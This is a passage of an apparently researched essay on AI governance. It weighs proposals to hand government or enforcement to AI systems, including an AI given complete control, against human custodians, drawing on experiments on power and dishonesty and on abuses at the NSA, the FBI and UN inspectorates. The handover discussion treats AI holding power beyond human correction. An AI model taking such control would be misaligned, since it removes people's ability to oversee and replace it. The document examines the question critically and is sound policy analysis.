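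The blogger Scott Alexander described five versions of this proposal in the essay *Against Against Handover*. In "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, an AI with good values wins an election. In the "Parliament of Angels", each person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. A third version, which Parekh lists as the "Night Watchman", shares its name with political theorists' term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. That would be close to a global enforcement system. The most extreme version gives an AI complete control. According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, a critical response by Zhou (2026), Alexander argues that an AI with godlike intelligence and benevolence would need only the instruction "Please arrange the universe as you see fit". But if people already knew that a custodian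 was perfectly benevolent, the problem of selecting one would already be solved.

The Parliament of Angels would spread power much more widely. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) had already proposed giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, to make direct democracy possible again. This would be a threshold scheme with billions of shares, but the shares would not be independent if most delegates ran on a few companies' models.

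Supporters of handing decisions to AI often compare it with self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports their argument that people should drive much less once statistics show that machines drive more safely, and that refusing to hand over other decisions would likewise become irrational or even unethical. The comparison is weaker for enforcement because people disagree about which research governments should forbid, while nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. Catastrophes are also too rare to provide a record like the one researchers can build by counting crashes over many miles of driving. Tests could show that an AI detected planted violations better than human inspectors, but they could not show that it prohibited the right things.

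Sources told Mills that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many other decisions, even if they made them less well. A spokesperson told Mills Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

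After Mills's article appeared, Amodei rejected the idea of handing government to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to rule themselves. *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he said the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, which he distinguished from automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing cancer drugs. His objection would hold even if an AI governed better than people do, because it concerns who has the right to decide. The distinction is harder to apply to enforcement, which includes both tasks, such as checking whether a data centre has exceeded a limit, and acts of government, such as deciding whether to shut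 down a country's data centres.

Williams (2026) rejects Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders are evidence against it. Executives at Meta and OpenAI spoke against surrendering human agency, though both companies compete with Anthropic.

Opponents of handover have struggled to describe an alternative. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak does not expect this to succeed on the present course. Mowshowitz thinks every plan for avoiding handover is at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligence at all. That would require a way to stop everyone else from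 building it, which is the problem a global enforcement system was supposed to solve.

### How the selection problem returns

The main objection to machine guardians is that they move the selection problem to an earlier stage without solving it:

1. Every machine guardian follows rules or goals that someone wrote, in a system that someone built or trained.
2. After it starts work, either some people can correct or replace it, or nobody can.
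3. If some people can, they hold the key, and the machine is their instrument.
4. If nobody can, the builders have used the key once on everyone's behalf, and their mistakes are permanent.
5. In both cases the outcome depends on people whom somebody has to choose and trust.

The people who sign updates to Petrie and colleagues' chips are in the position that step 3 describes. Goertzel's Nanny would be closer to step 4, because it would be inhibited from changing its goals. Yudkowsky's plan reduces the builders' influence over the values but leaves the builders in charge of the method for finding those values. Parekh makes a similar point about politics: the more likely handover in the next decade, he argues, is to a few AI companies and the governments that regulate them.

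Supporters of machine guardians can reply that designs are easier to check than officials, because anyone can read a published design before it takes effect and nobody can read an official's intentions. People also have to check a fixed design only once, but must watch officials for as long as the office exists. If a single design team has a 95 percent chance of being honest, the risk of dishonesty stays at 5 percent for the life of the system. With twelve successive directors, each equally likely to be honest, the risk that at least one is dishonest rises to 46 percent.

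This reply holds only if the published design determines what the machine does. A program that compares a number with a limit meets this condition, because rival experts can read every line. A governing AI meets it less easily. Its goal might be public, but its behaviour would also depend on how well training instilled that goal, which is a separate and difficult question. The reply is therefore strongest for machines that replace the least human judgement.

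The machines in use must also match the published design. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart to compare them with their blueprints, and monitoring the factories. This needs inspectors, but their job is simpler than judging a government's intentions, and each rival state can send its own.

The design must also stay fixed, which is hardest when the system regulates AI. A DNA synthesis machine that blocked the known genome of smallpox might need few changes, because that sequence does not change. A limit on training operations would soon be out of date if algorithms kept improving. Petrie and colleagues made their system flexible for this reason, but every update is another decision that people must trust. Updates every three months would total 400 in a century. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of introducing a harmful rule, the chance of at least one would be about 33 percent.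 The system would do better than the twelve directors only if the risk per update were below about 0.15 percent.

Designers could limit what an update can change. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible baseline rules, which would prevent the signers from ever blocking some uses of a chip. A compulsory waiting period would give outsiders time to read each update before it took effect. The signers would probably want an exception for emergencies, and someone would have to decide what counted as an emergency.

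## Who seeks power over others, and what power does to them

Dividing the key or giving machines most of the work still leaves some people with power that others lack. Supporters and opponents of a global enforcement system disagree first about what those people would be like. Dishonest or domineering people may be more likely to apply for such posts and win promotion (selection). Ordinary people may also behave worse once they have power (change in office). Careful recruitment could help with selection but would do much less about change in office, because power would affect good recruits too.

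### Hayek and Besley on who gets to the top

In "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about regimes that try to run a whole society according to one plan. Their leaders need a large, united following, and Hayek thought the easiest people to unite were those who hold few firm convictions or share an enemy. These regimes also need officials who will deceive and intimidate people for them. People with ordinary scruples refuse, so being willing to do these things helps others win promotion.

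Small advantages in promotion can add up. Suppose one recruit in five is unscrupulous, and at each of five promotions an unscrupulous person is one and a half times as likely to advance as anyone else. Unscrupulous people would then hold about two-thirds of the top posts. If promotion favoured scrupulous people by the same margin, unscrupulous people would hold about 3 percent.

Hayek's argument applies to an enforcement body only if the work drives decent people away. Counting chips in a warehouse probably wouldn't, but listening to private conversations or ordering a strike on a foreign laboratory might, and the staff who stayed would be those who minded least.

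The economist Timothy Besley gave a more general account in *Political Selection* (2005). People seek office when it offers them more than their other options, whether through the salary, the satisfaction of serving the public or the chance to make money corruptly. Parties and voters then choose among those who come forward, and later elections remove some of the bad choices. On this account, whether the worst or the best people get on top depends on what the job offers and how people win it.

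### How a dice game reveals cheating

Much of the evidence on selection comes from games in which players can lie for money and nobody can prove it. Suppose 600 people each roll a die in private and win a prize for reporting a six. About 100 should roll one. If 200 report a six, then about 100 of the roughly 500 who didn't roll one must have lied, or one in five. About half of the 200 told the truth, but nobody can tell which ones.

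Repeating the game gives a rough estimate for each player. In a Danish version, players silently guess a number, watch a die roll on a screen and then report what they guessed. They do this 40 times. An honest player guesses correctly one time in six. A player who cheats a share *c* of the time reports a correct guess with probability 1/6 + (5/6)*c*, so researchers can estimate *c* from the number of correct guesses:

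*c* = 6/5 × (correct guesses/40 − 1/6)

Twenty correct guesses give an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. Five give minus 5 percent, an impossible rate that shows how much luck affects the result. An honest player has about a 12 percent chance of making ten or more correct guesses, so it would be unfair to accuse everyone who did. These errors largely cancel out across hundreds of players, so the game can show that one group cheats more than another. But as CPH Post's *Finance sector attracts dishonest students, study finds* (2019) explained, it does not support conclusions about individuals.

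### Opposite results in India and Denmark

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang had 669 final-year students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Honest students would report 147 points on average. The median student reported 164, and 34 percent reported totals that only about 1 percent of honest players would reach. Students who reported above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job than those below it. This difference was only marginally significant, but the link was clearer across the full range of scores. Students who gave less to charity in another game were also more likely to want government work.

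Hanna and Wang then tested whether the game predicted misconduct at work. They gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets as prizes, and compared the scores with records from surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over more than two years. Nurses who scored above the median were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. Their scores did not predict whether the doctor at the same centre was absent, which suggests that the result was not just a sign of badly run clinics.

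The pattern was reversed in Denmark. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time, and the others 46 percent. The gap was about three guesses out of 40, worth roughly a dollar. Generous students cheated less and were more likely to prefer public service, while those who cared most about pay cheated more and tended to avoid it. These differences in motive accounted for about 30 percent of the gap.

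The contrast fits Besley's account. Graduates like these start on about 5,000 kroner (some $830) a month less in the Danish public sector than in the private sector, and corruption is rare, so a greedy student has little reason to apply. In many developing countries, public jobs pay better than private ones and offer more opportunities for bribes. Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between public and private jobs at different salaries. The higher the public pay, the less honest the students who chose public jobs were on average. When public jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more than private ones, the students who chose them cheated more than those who chose private jobs. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the researchers did not test whether opportunities for corruption had a similar effect.

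A global inspectorate might attract both people who want to protect humanity and people who want to sell secrets to companies and governments. Some people also join an enforcement body because they believe in its work, and *Trust the Police?* describes such self-selection into the German police.

*Allure of Power* (2025) describes an experiment that measures the desire for power itself, which dice games do not. Participants pay for control over another player's results. The experiment separates the appeal of deciding what others get from the appeal of discretion and of recognition, and records how often people buy power they never use.

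### What happened to leaders chosen at random

In Hanna and Wang's study, nurses who had worked longer for the government reported higher dice scores. Perhaps dishonest nurses stayed longer, or the job made nurses less honest. An experiment can separate these explanations by giving power to people at random.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with students at a Swiss business school. In their first experiment they made 162 students leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader could keep the default payment, share more equally, or take 50 extra points at a cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, to take 150 points at a cost of 180. The share of leaders who took extra for themselves rose with both kinds of power:

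| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

These leaders may not have become worse people. The fourth option offered three times as much money, and some may have been willing all along to harm followers for that amount but not for the smaller one. Three followers also shared the loss, so each lost only a third as much as a single follower would have, which may have made the harm easier to ignore.

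The second experiment followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and about 3 percent chose the selfish option. Every leader began with one follower and three options. At the second stage, 72 leaders gained two more followers, and at the third they gained the fourth option.

Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 percent of those with low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. When leaders gained followers, the estimated chance that they would choose selfishly all five times rose from 20 to 25 percent, a borderline result. It then rose to 39 percent when they gained the more lucrative option. For leaders whose power stayed the same, it remained between 13 and 15 percent. The temptation of the more lucrative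 option therefore explains much of the change, though in the first experiment followers mattered about as much as options.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) reports a new experiment that varied the same two kinds of power. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, and leaders with more discretion were able to act in their own interest.

### Whether good character protects people

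In the Swiss experiment, leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire took less at first, but gaining power made them more selfish about as much as it did other leaders. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. In a follow-up by Mead and colleagues (2018), 206 people were told they had earned the best leadership score, but only half became the "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* gives the researchers' explanation in its title.

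*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) found that the effect of power depended on moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's idea of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral issues and people with a weak one less alert.

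The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a questionnaire about honesty does not measure moral identity. Bendahan and colleagues also gave leaders control over other people's money, whereas DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power. The kind of power may matter as well. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018), in *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, linked aggression and exploitation to power over other people, but not to control over one's own work. An inspectorate could let inspectors plan their own day without letting them choose whom to punish.

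Low rank does not guarantee honesty either. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links having less power to lying more for self-promotion, which could affect junior analysts who want to impress their superiors.

### Meta-analyses and failed replications

The largest review supports the view that power can bring out both good and bad behaviour. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey, combined 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants. People with more power paid more attention to rewards, felt more positive emotions and were less inhibited. Sabey compares power to caffeine in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but power was also linked to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

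Studies that look specifically at ethics link power to both worse and better behaviour. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023) combined 132 samples and found more unethical behaviour among people with power, but less among those with status, meaning the respect of others. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that gaining power did more than gaining status to encourage helpful acts that brought no personal benefit. Helping and cheating are different behaviours, so both results could be right. A correlation between power and misconduct could also arise because people prone to misconduct are more likely to gain power.

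In many older experiments, researchers asked people to remember or imagine being powerful, a technique known as priming, instead of giving them real power. Participants could sometimes guess what the researchers hoped to find. Other priming research has a poor record. Its best-known claim was that reading words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the evidence published by 2012 was compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one, and later studies with methods fixed in advance largely failed to repeat such findings.

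Early experiments suggested that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested this with 200 people in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*. Participants reported feeling more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks did not change. Experiments that give leaders actual control over money test real rather than imagined power, but there are far fewer of them.

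### From student games to world-scale power

The sums in these games were small. An Indian student could earn at most 126 rupees (about $2.80) from the dice, and the Swiss leaders in the longer experiment earned about $59 on average. The size of the prize made no difference in Barfort and colleagues' pilot tests, but no university could offer students a life-changing bribe. The 39 and 78 percent in the Swiss table are therefore not forecasts of how many custodians would abuse a shutdown switch.

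Students are also young and have little experience of power. In Denmark, however, the state recruits from the kind of students that Barfort and colleagues studied. Every deputy secretary in the Danish government had a degree in one of the three subjects their study covered. Hanna and Wang's study of nurses shows that behaviour in a game with trivial prizes can predict misconduct at work, although missing a shift is far less serious than helping a government hide a weapon.

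The experiments show the direction of an influence better than its likely strength in office. Because the Swiss researchers chose leaders at random, the difference between their groups is evidence that power itself made people more selfish, at least in that setting. The leaders were anonymous, and nobody could punish them. Courts and rival custodians might restrain a real official, while secrecy and much larger rewards might make abuse more likely.

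The games also measure only one kind of wrongdoing, taking money at other people's expense. Some custodians might report every die roll truthfully but refuse to give up emergency powers because they believed that only they could prevent a catastrophe.

### Pay, screening, rotation and lottery

The Danish results suggest that very high salaries are a poor way to attract honest custodians, at least where honest people already want the job. Moderate increases would matter less, since each extra 1,000 kroner a month in public pay would narrow the gap in cheating between public and private candidates by about 0.4 percentage points. But Barfort and colleagues studied who would apply, and did not test whether badly paid officials are more likely to take bribes.

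Screening for honesty is difficult. Hanna and Wang found no link between ability and cheating, so a harder entrance examination would probably not select more honest candidates. Nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery did not predict which of them would be absent. The dice game did, but only weakly, and it would stop working if candidates knew its purpose, because they could report average rolls. Even an accurate test on the day of appointment might not show how someone would respond to power.

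None of these experiments tested rotation. The Swiss leaders whose power stayed the same did not become more selfish over fifteen decisions, which suggests that additional power did more harm than time in charge. If so, replacing custodians every few years would achieve little if each new one received full power on the first day. But a single laboratory session cannot show what ten years in office would do to a custodian, or whether rotation would prevent inspectors from becoming too friendly with the companies they inspect.

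A lottery would remove self-selection, which helps only if the people who seek office are worse than average. In Denmark, students who favoured public administration cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the average student, so a lottery would not have helped there. In India it might have improved honesty slightly. But a lottery does not prevent people from changing once they hold office. Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders by lot, and 78 percent of those with the most power took extra money. Removing the most lucrative option reduced that to 61 percent, and leaving each leader with only one follower reduced it to 39 percent.

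## How existing oversight bodies have behaved

Intelligence agencies, courts and international inspectorates have held real power for decades, and some have left records detailed enough to measure their behavior. Those records make it possible to test the prediction that custodians would abuse a global system for ordinary reasons and that the people meant to stop them would often fail. Governments once negotiated over a body with worldwide enforcement powers but never created it.

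### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in *The Baruch Plan*, a speech he gave for the United States to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Since no state could lawfully run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found a state running one would not have to work out what it was for.

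Baruch's main dispute with Moscow was over the veto held by each permanent member of the Security Council. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. To reduce that danger, he wanted the plants and stockpiles spread around the world. He devoted one sentence to the staff, who were to be competent and, as far as possible, international. Like Bostrom decades later, he did not say who would appoint the people in charge.

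The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of events as much as about the veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Until then it would remain the only country with the bomb, while the Authority surveyed everyone else's uranium. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. He proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported in a telegram. Critics at the United Nations objected that the ban had no effective means of enforcement. The Soviet delegation replied that the General Assembly had asked for a prohibition as well as controls. By 1948 Moscow was willing to have the ban and the controls take effect together, but the two sides still disagreed about how much the Authority should own and run.

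Other delegates doubted from the start that the great powers would give up the veto. Time reported that Baruch's speech was warmly received in the hall, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Most UN members were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so Soviet leaders had reason to expect that the United States would control an authority without a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

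A different design might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Because the Authority never existed, its history provides no evidence about how custodians behave, but it does show how hard it is to get rival powers to accept the same custodian. The US and Chinese vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would meet the Soviet objection, but they would also give violators the protection that Baruch refused to allow.

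### Spying on husbands and girlfriends

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, provides an unusually precise record of individual misconduct. In August 2013, after press reports of deliberate abuse, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, to ask for details (River Cities' Reader, 2013). The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a list of 12 confirmed cases of intentional misuse since the start of 2003.

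In seven of the twelve cases, the target was the employee's current or former partner. An eighth investigation began when a woman suspected that the man she was sleeping with was listening to her calls. He had monitored the telephone numbers of nine foreign women over about five years. One employee targeted an unknown number she had found in her husband's phone because she thought he was unfaithful. Another searched for his girlfriend's number "out of curiosity". A third said she routinely entered the numbers of foreigners she met socially, to make sure they were not "shady characters". On his first day with access, a soldier looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and later said he had wanted to practise.

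The cases came to light in several ways:

| How the agency learned of the misuse | Cases |
|---|---|
| Audit of search records | 4 |
| Internal compliance office | 1 |
| The employee's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 |
| A complaint by someone who suspected it | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 |

One audit caught the soldier within four days. But Ellard did not credit an audit with uncovering any of the seven cases that involved civilian employees posted abroad, and one of those employees kept the abuse secret for seven years, until a polygraph test was due. The software also prevented some abuse. It blocked the curious boyfriend's search for his own home number because the number belonged to an American.

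The NSA was better at detecting abuse than at punishing it. Seven of the twelve retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them. The others received penalties such as reprimands, cuts in rank or pay, or loss of access. CNN's *NSA: Some used spying power to snoop on lovers* counted at least six referrals to the Justice Department and found no sign that any had led to charges.

Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for an agency with tens of thousands of employees. More reports came out on Christmas Eve 2014, after the American Civil Liberties Union filed a freedom of information request. Many of them seemed to describe mistakes, some potentially serious, but one employee had searched her spouse's personal telephone directory for names and numbers to target (The Intercept, 2014).

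### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Some abuses involve no private motive. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies. Americans' messages to those foreigners enter the same databases, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Its staff may look for information about an American only if the search is reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

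In an April 2022 opinion, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described nearly 300,000 improper searches that the FBI had logged between 2020 and early 2021 (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). FBI staff had looked up 133 people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020, and an analyst had run a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread" and warned that he might limit the number of staff with access, but he approved the surveillance programme for another year.

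The Office of the Director of National Intelligence pointed out in *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023) that all these searches took place before the FBI finished a series of fixes that began in summer 2021. The court had heard a similar defence before. Nakashima (2021) reports in *Federal court approved FBI's continued use of warrantless surveillance power* that another judge renewed the programme in November 2020 despite repeated violations, noting that they had happened before the FBI made improvements.

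The court learned of the violations because the government reported them. It relies on such reports, which come largely from Justice Department reviews. The public learned of the violations because a 2015 law, passed after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, requires the government to publish the court's significant opinions. The government still took about 13 months to publish this one. A later opinion showed that the FBI had also searched for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief, according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023). In that opinion, the court credited the FBI with progress.

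The number of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. It rose to 7,413 in 2025, which ODNI described as a slight increase, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That increase was 34 percent. These totals include both proper and improper searches, so they do not measure how often the FBI still broke the rules.

The totals may also be too low, because nobody can count a search that leaves no record. In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts extract Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records, according to *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). The government had until 13 September to publish this ruling. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the government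 missed the deadline, and the ruling was still secret in early December.

Congress has a stronger check, because Section 702 expires unless legislators renew it. They let it lapse on 12 June 2026. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that this was partly because some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages and many Democrats did not trust the officials who would run the programme. President Trump later said he would approve a renewal only together with an unrelated election bill.

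The law's expiry date was supposed to stop the surveillance unless Congress renewed it, but collection continued under a one-year certification that the court had approved in March. The government's position, which no court has tested, is that collection can go on until the certification expires in March 2027. Legislators then felt much less urgency to renew the law. In November, leading members of both parties tried to restore it before the newly elected Congress took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named two senior Democrats among them, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. By 18 November the negotiators had not settled whether to include it.

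### Watchdogs whom the president dismissed

Inspectors general like Ellard audit government departments from within and report to both Congress and the head of the department. In January 2025, less than a week into his second term, President Trump fired more than a dozen of them. American Oversight, a campaign group that opposes the administration, calls this a purge in *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. A federal judge agreed that the firings were illegal, because Trump had given Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law requires.

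Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, led by Robert Storch, who had been the Pentagon's inspector general and, before that, the NSA's. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

Also in January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board examines counterterrorism programmes, and ODNI had sent it the classified version of the 2022 opinion on the FBI. In 2023 the same three had formed the majority that recommended requiring court approval for searches of Americans' messages under Section 702. Their removal left one member, too few for the board to begin new investigations or issue reports in its own name. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals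 were illegal and ordered two of the three reinstated, but an appeals court suspended that order in the summer.

Courts are still deciding how far the president's power to fire officials extends. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August 2026 that an appeals court would consider the firing of two immigration judges that autumn. The notice rule was a compromise between protecting honest watchdogs and letting a president remove bad ones. It made dismissal slower and more public, but a president who ignored it still got rid of the watchdogs.

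### International inspectors and their patrons

In 1991 the Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Because UNSCOM had no intelligence service, it borrowed experts and equipment from member states, especially the United States. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's system of remote cameras and listened to Iraqi military communications for about three years without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

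Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and used the accusation as an excuse to obstruct them, and part of it turned out to be true. UNSCOM's inspectors had left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and no weapons inspectors under the Security Council's disarmament mandate returned for almost four years. The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. This addressed the inspectors' divided loyalty, but UNMOVIC still needed intelligence from governments.

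The United States more openly pressured the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical arms. Its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, was trying to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty and accept its inspections. Bustani believed Washington wanted him removed because inspections would have weakened the case for invading Iraq. American officials accused him of mismanagement. They also had leverage because the United States paid about a fifth of the organization's budget.

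In April 2002 the member states removed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, less than two years after they had unanimously reappointed him. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful because the head of an international body could not be independent if members could remove him at will. The tribunal awarded him damages, but, much like the American inspectors general, he won his case without returning to the job.

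Patrons can also try to influence the governments that vote. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compares the aid each developing country received while it held one of the Council's ten two-year seats, which carry no veto, with what it received in other years. American aid rose by an average of 59 percent, or about $16 million a year, and UN aid by 8 percent. In years when the Council dealt with major events, the American increase was about $45 million.

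The extra aid arrived around the time of the election and disappeared soon after the term ended. This timing fits payment for the seat better than the alternative explanation, that improved relations with Washington brought a country both the seat and the aid. The study does not show that the money changed anyone's vote. It does suggest that members of a global enforcement council would be offered money even if they were honest when they joined, and that the offers would grow when the decisions mattered most.

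### Inspectors and states that resisted

The clearest case of resistance came a year after Bustani's dismissal and also concerned Iraq. The United States and Britain wanted support for an invasion, on the grounds that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, privately suspected that Iraq had kept some, but his inspectors reported what they could confirm. They found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range, and they supervised the destruction of about 70. They did not find stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and on 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the inspectors needed months to finish the remaining work.

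At the same meeting, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. He also said the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no revived programme either.

Smaller states resisted too. Six undecided members of the Council, including Guinea and Cameroon, were under heavy pressure to support the war. In a secret memo, an NSA official asked British colleagues to help eavesdrop on several of the delegations. Katharine Gun, a British translator, leaked the memo to a newspaper. The sponsors withdrew their draft resolution on 17 March without a vote. France had threatened a veto, so the six did not decide the outcome alone, but even with the promise of aid, the sponsors had not secured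 a majority.

Resistance denied the invasion the Council's approval but did not prevent the war, which began on 20 March. The United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei in 2005 but found too little support among the IAEA's members, who reappointed him that June. Bustani had lost his post after the same government opposed him. ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, and other states were willing to support him. An inspector's courage therefore matters most when several governments can refuse to join a campaign for dismissal.

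Nuclear safeguards have also had successes that did not depend on a heroic official. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors took samples, and the mix of isotopes showed that it had done so several times. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but enforcement was less successful than detection, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, detection itself failed before 1991. Inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings. After that failure, the IAEA negotiated agreements with many states for wider access to information and undeclared places.

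### Abuses that nobody counted

These figures count only abuses that somebody noticed, recorded and released, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. A body with few recorded abuses may be honest or good at hiding them. The FBI's nearly 300,000 improper searches are on record because its computers logged each one, and an agency that kept no logs would have reported none.

When two independent methods detect abuse, the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose audits find 20 cases and polygraph tests find 20, with 10 cases on both lists. The polygraphs found half of the cases the audits found, so they probably found about half of all cases. That makes the total about 40, which means both methods missed about 10. This estimate isn't possible for the NSA because Ellard gave only one route of discovery for each of his 12 cases. But five of those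 discoveries depended on an admission or a polygraph, so other employees may have escaped detection by saying nothing and passing the test.

The counts also use different units. Ellard counted employees, one of whom had monitored nine women, while the court counted searches, and one analyst could run thousands of those in a batch. The ratio of 25,000 to one therefore doesn't measure how much worse the FBI behaved than the NSA. Most of the FBI's searches also seem to have come from careless or mistaken use of the rules, which harms privacy but is easier to correct than malice.

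Other gaps in the record make custodians look worse than they are. When an inspector refuses a bribe or an analyst decides not to look up a former girlfriend, there is usually nothing to report. Journalists and senators also ask for lists of abuses rather than records of proper conduct. The evidence is therefore enough to establish that ordinary motives lead to abuse even in bodies with strict rules, but not to estimate how often abuse would occur in a global system.

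### Whether the same checks would exist at world scale

Automatic logging would be the easiest safeguard to transfer to a global system, because computers can record searches anywhere. Logs exposed misuse at both the NSA and the FBI. A global system could give each rival member its own copy, so that no single director could erase an entry. Members would object that the logs revealed what the system was watching, and someone would still have to read them. A global inspectorate would also work mostly from distant posts, and the NSA's experience abroad suggests that central auditors may miss what happens there.

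National checks also protect some people more than others. The warrant requirement that reformers want for Section 702 would protect Americans but not the programme's foreign targets, who numbered an estimated 349,823 in 2025. Unlike Americans, people in other countries cannot vote out a US government that spies on them. Under a global system based in one country or run by two, most people would be in the same position as those foreigners unless the agreement gave everyone the same rights and a court in which to claim them.

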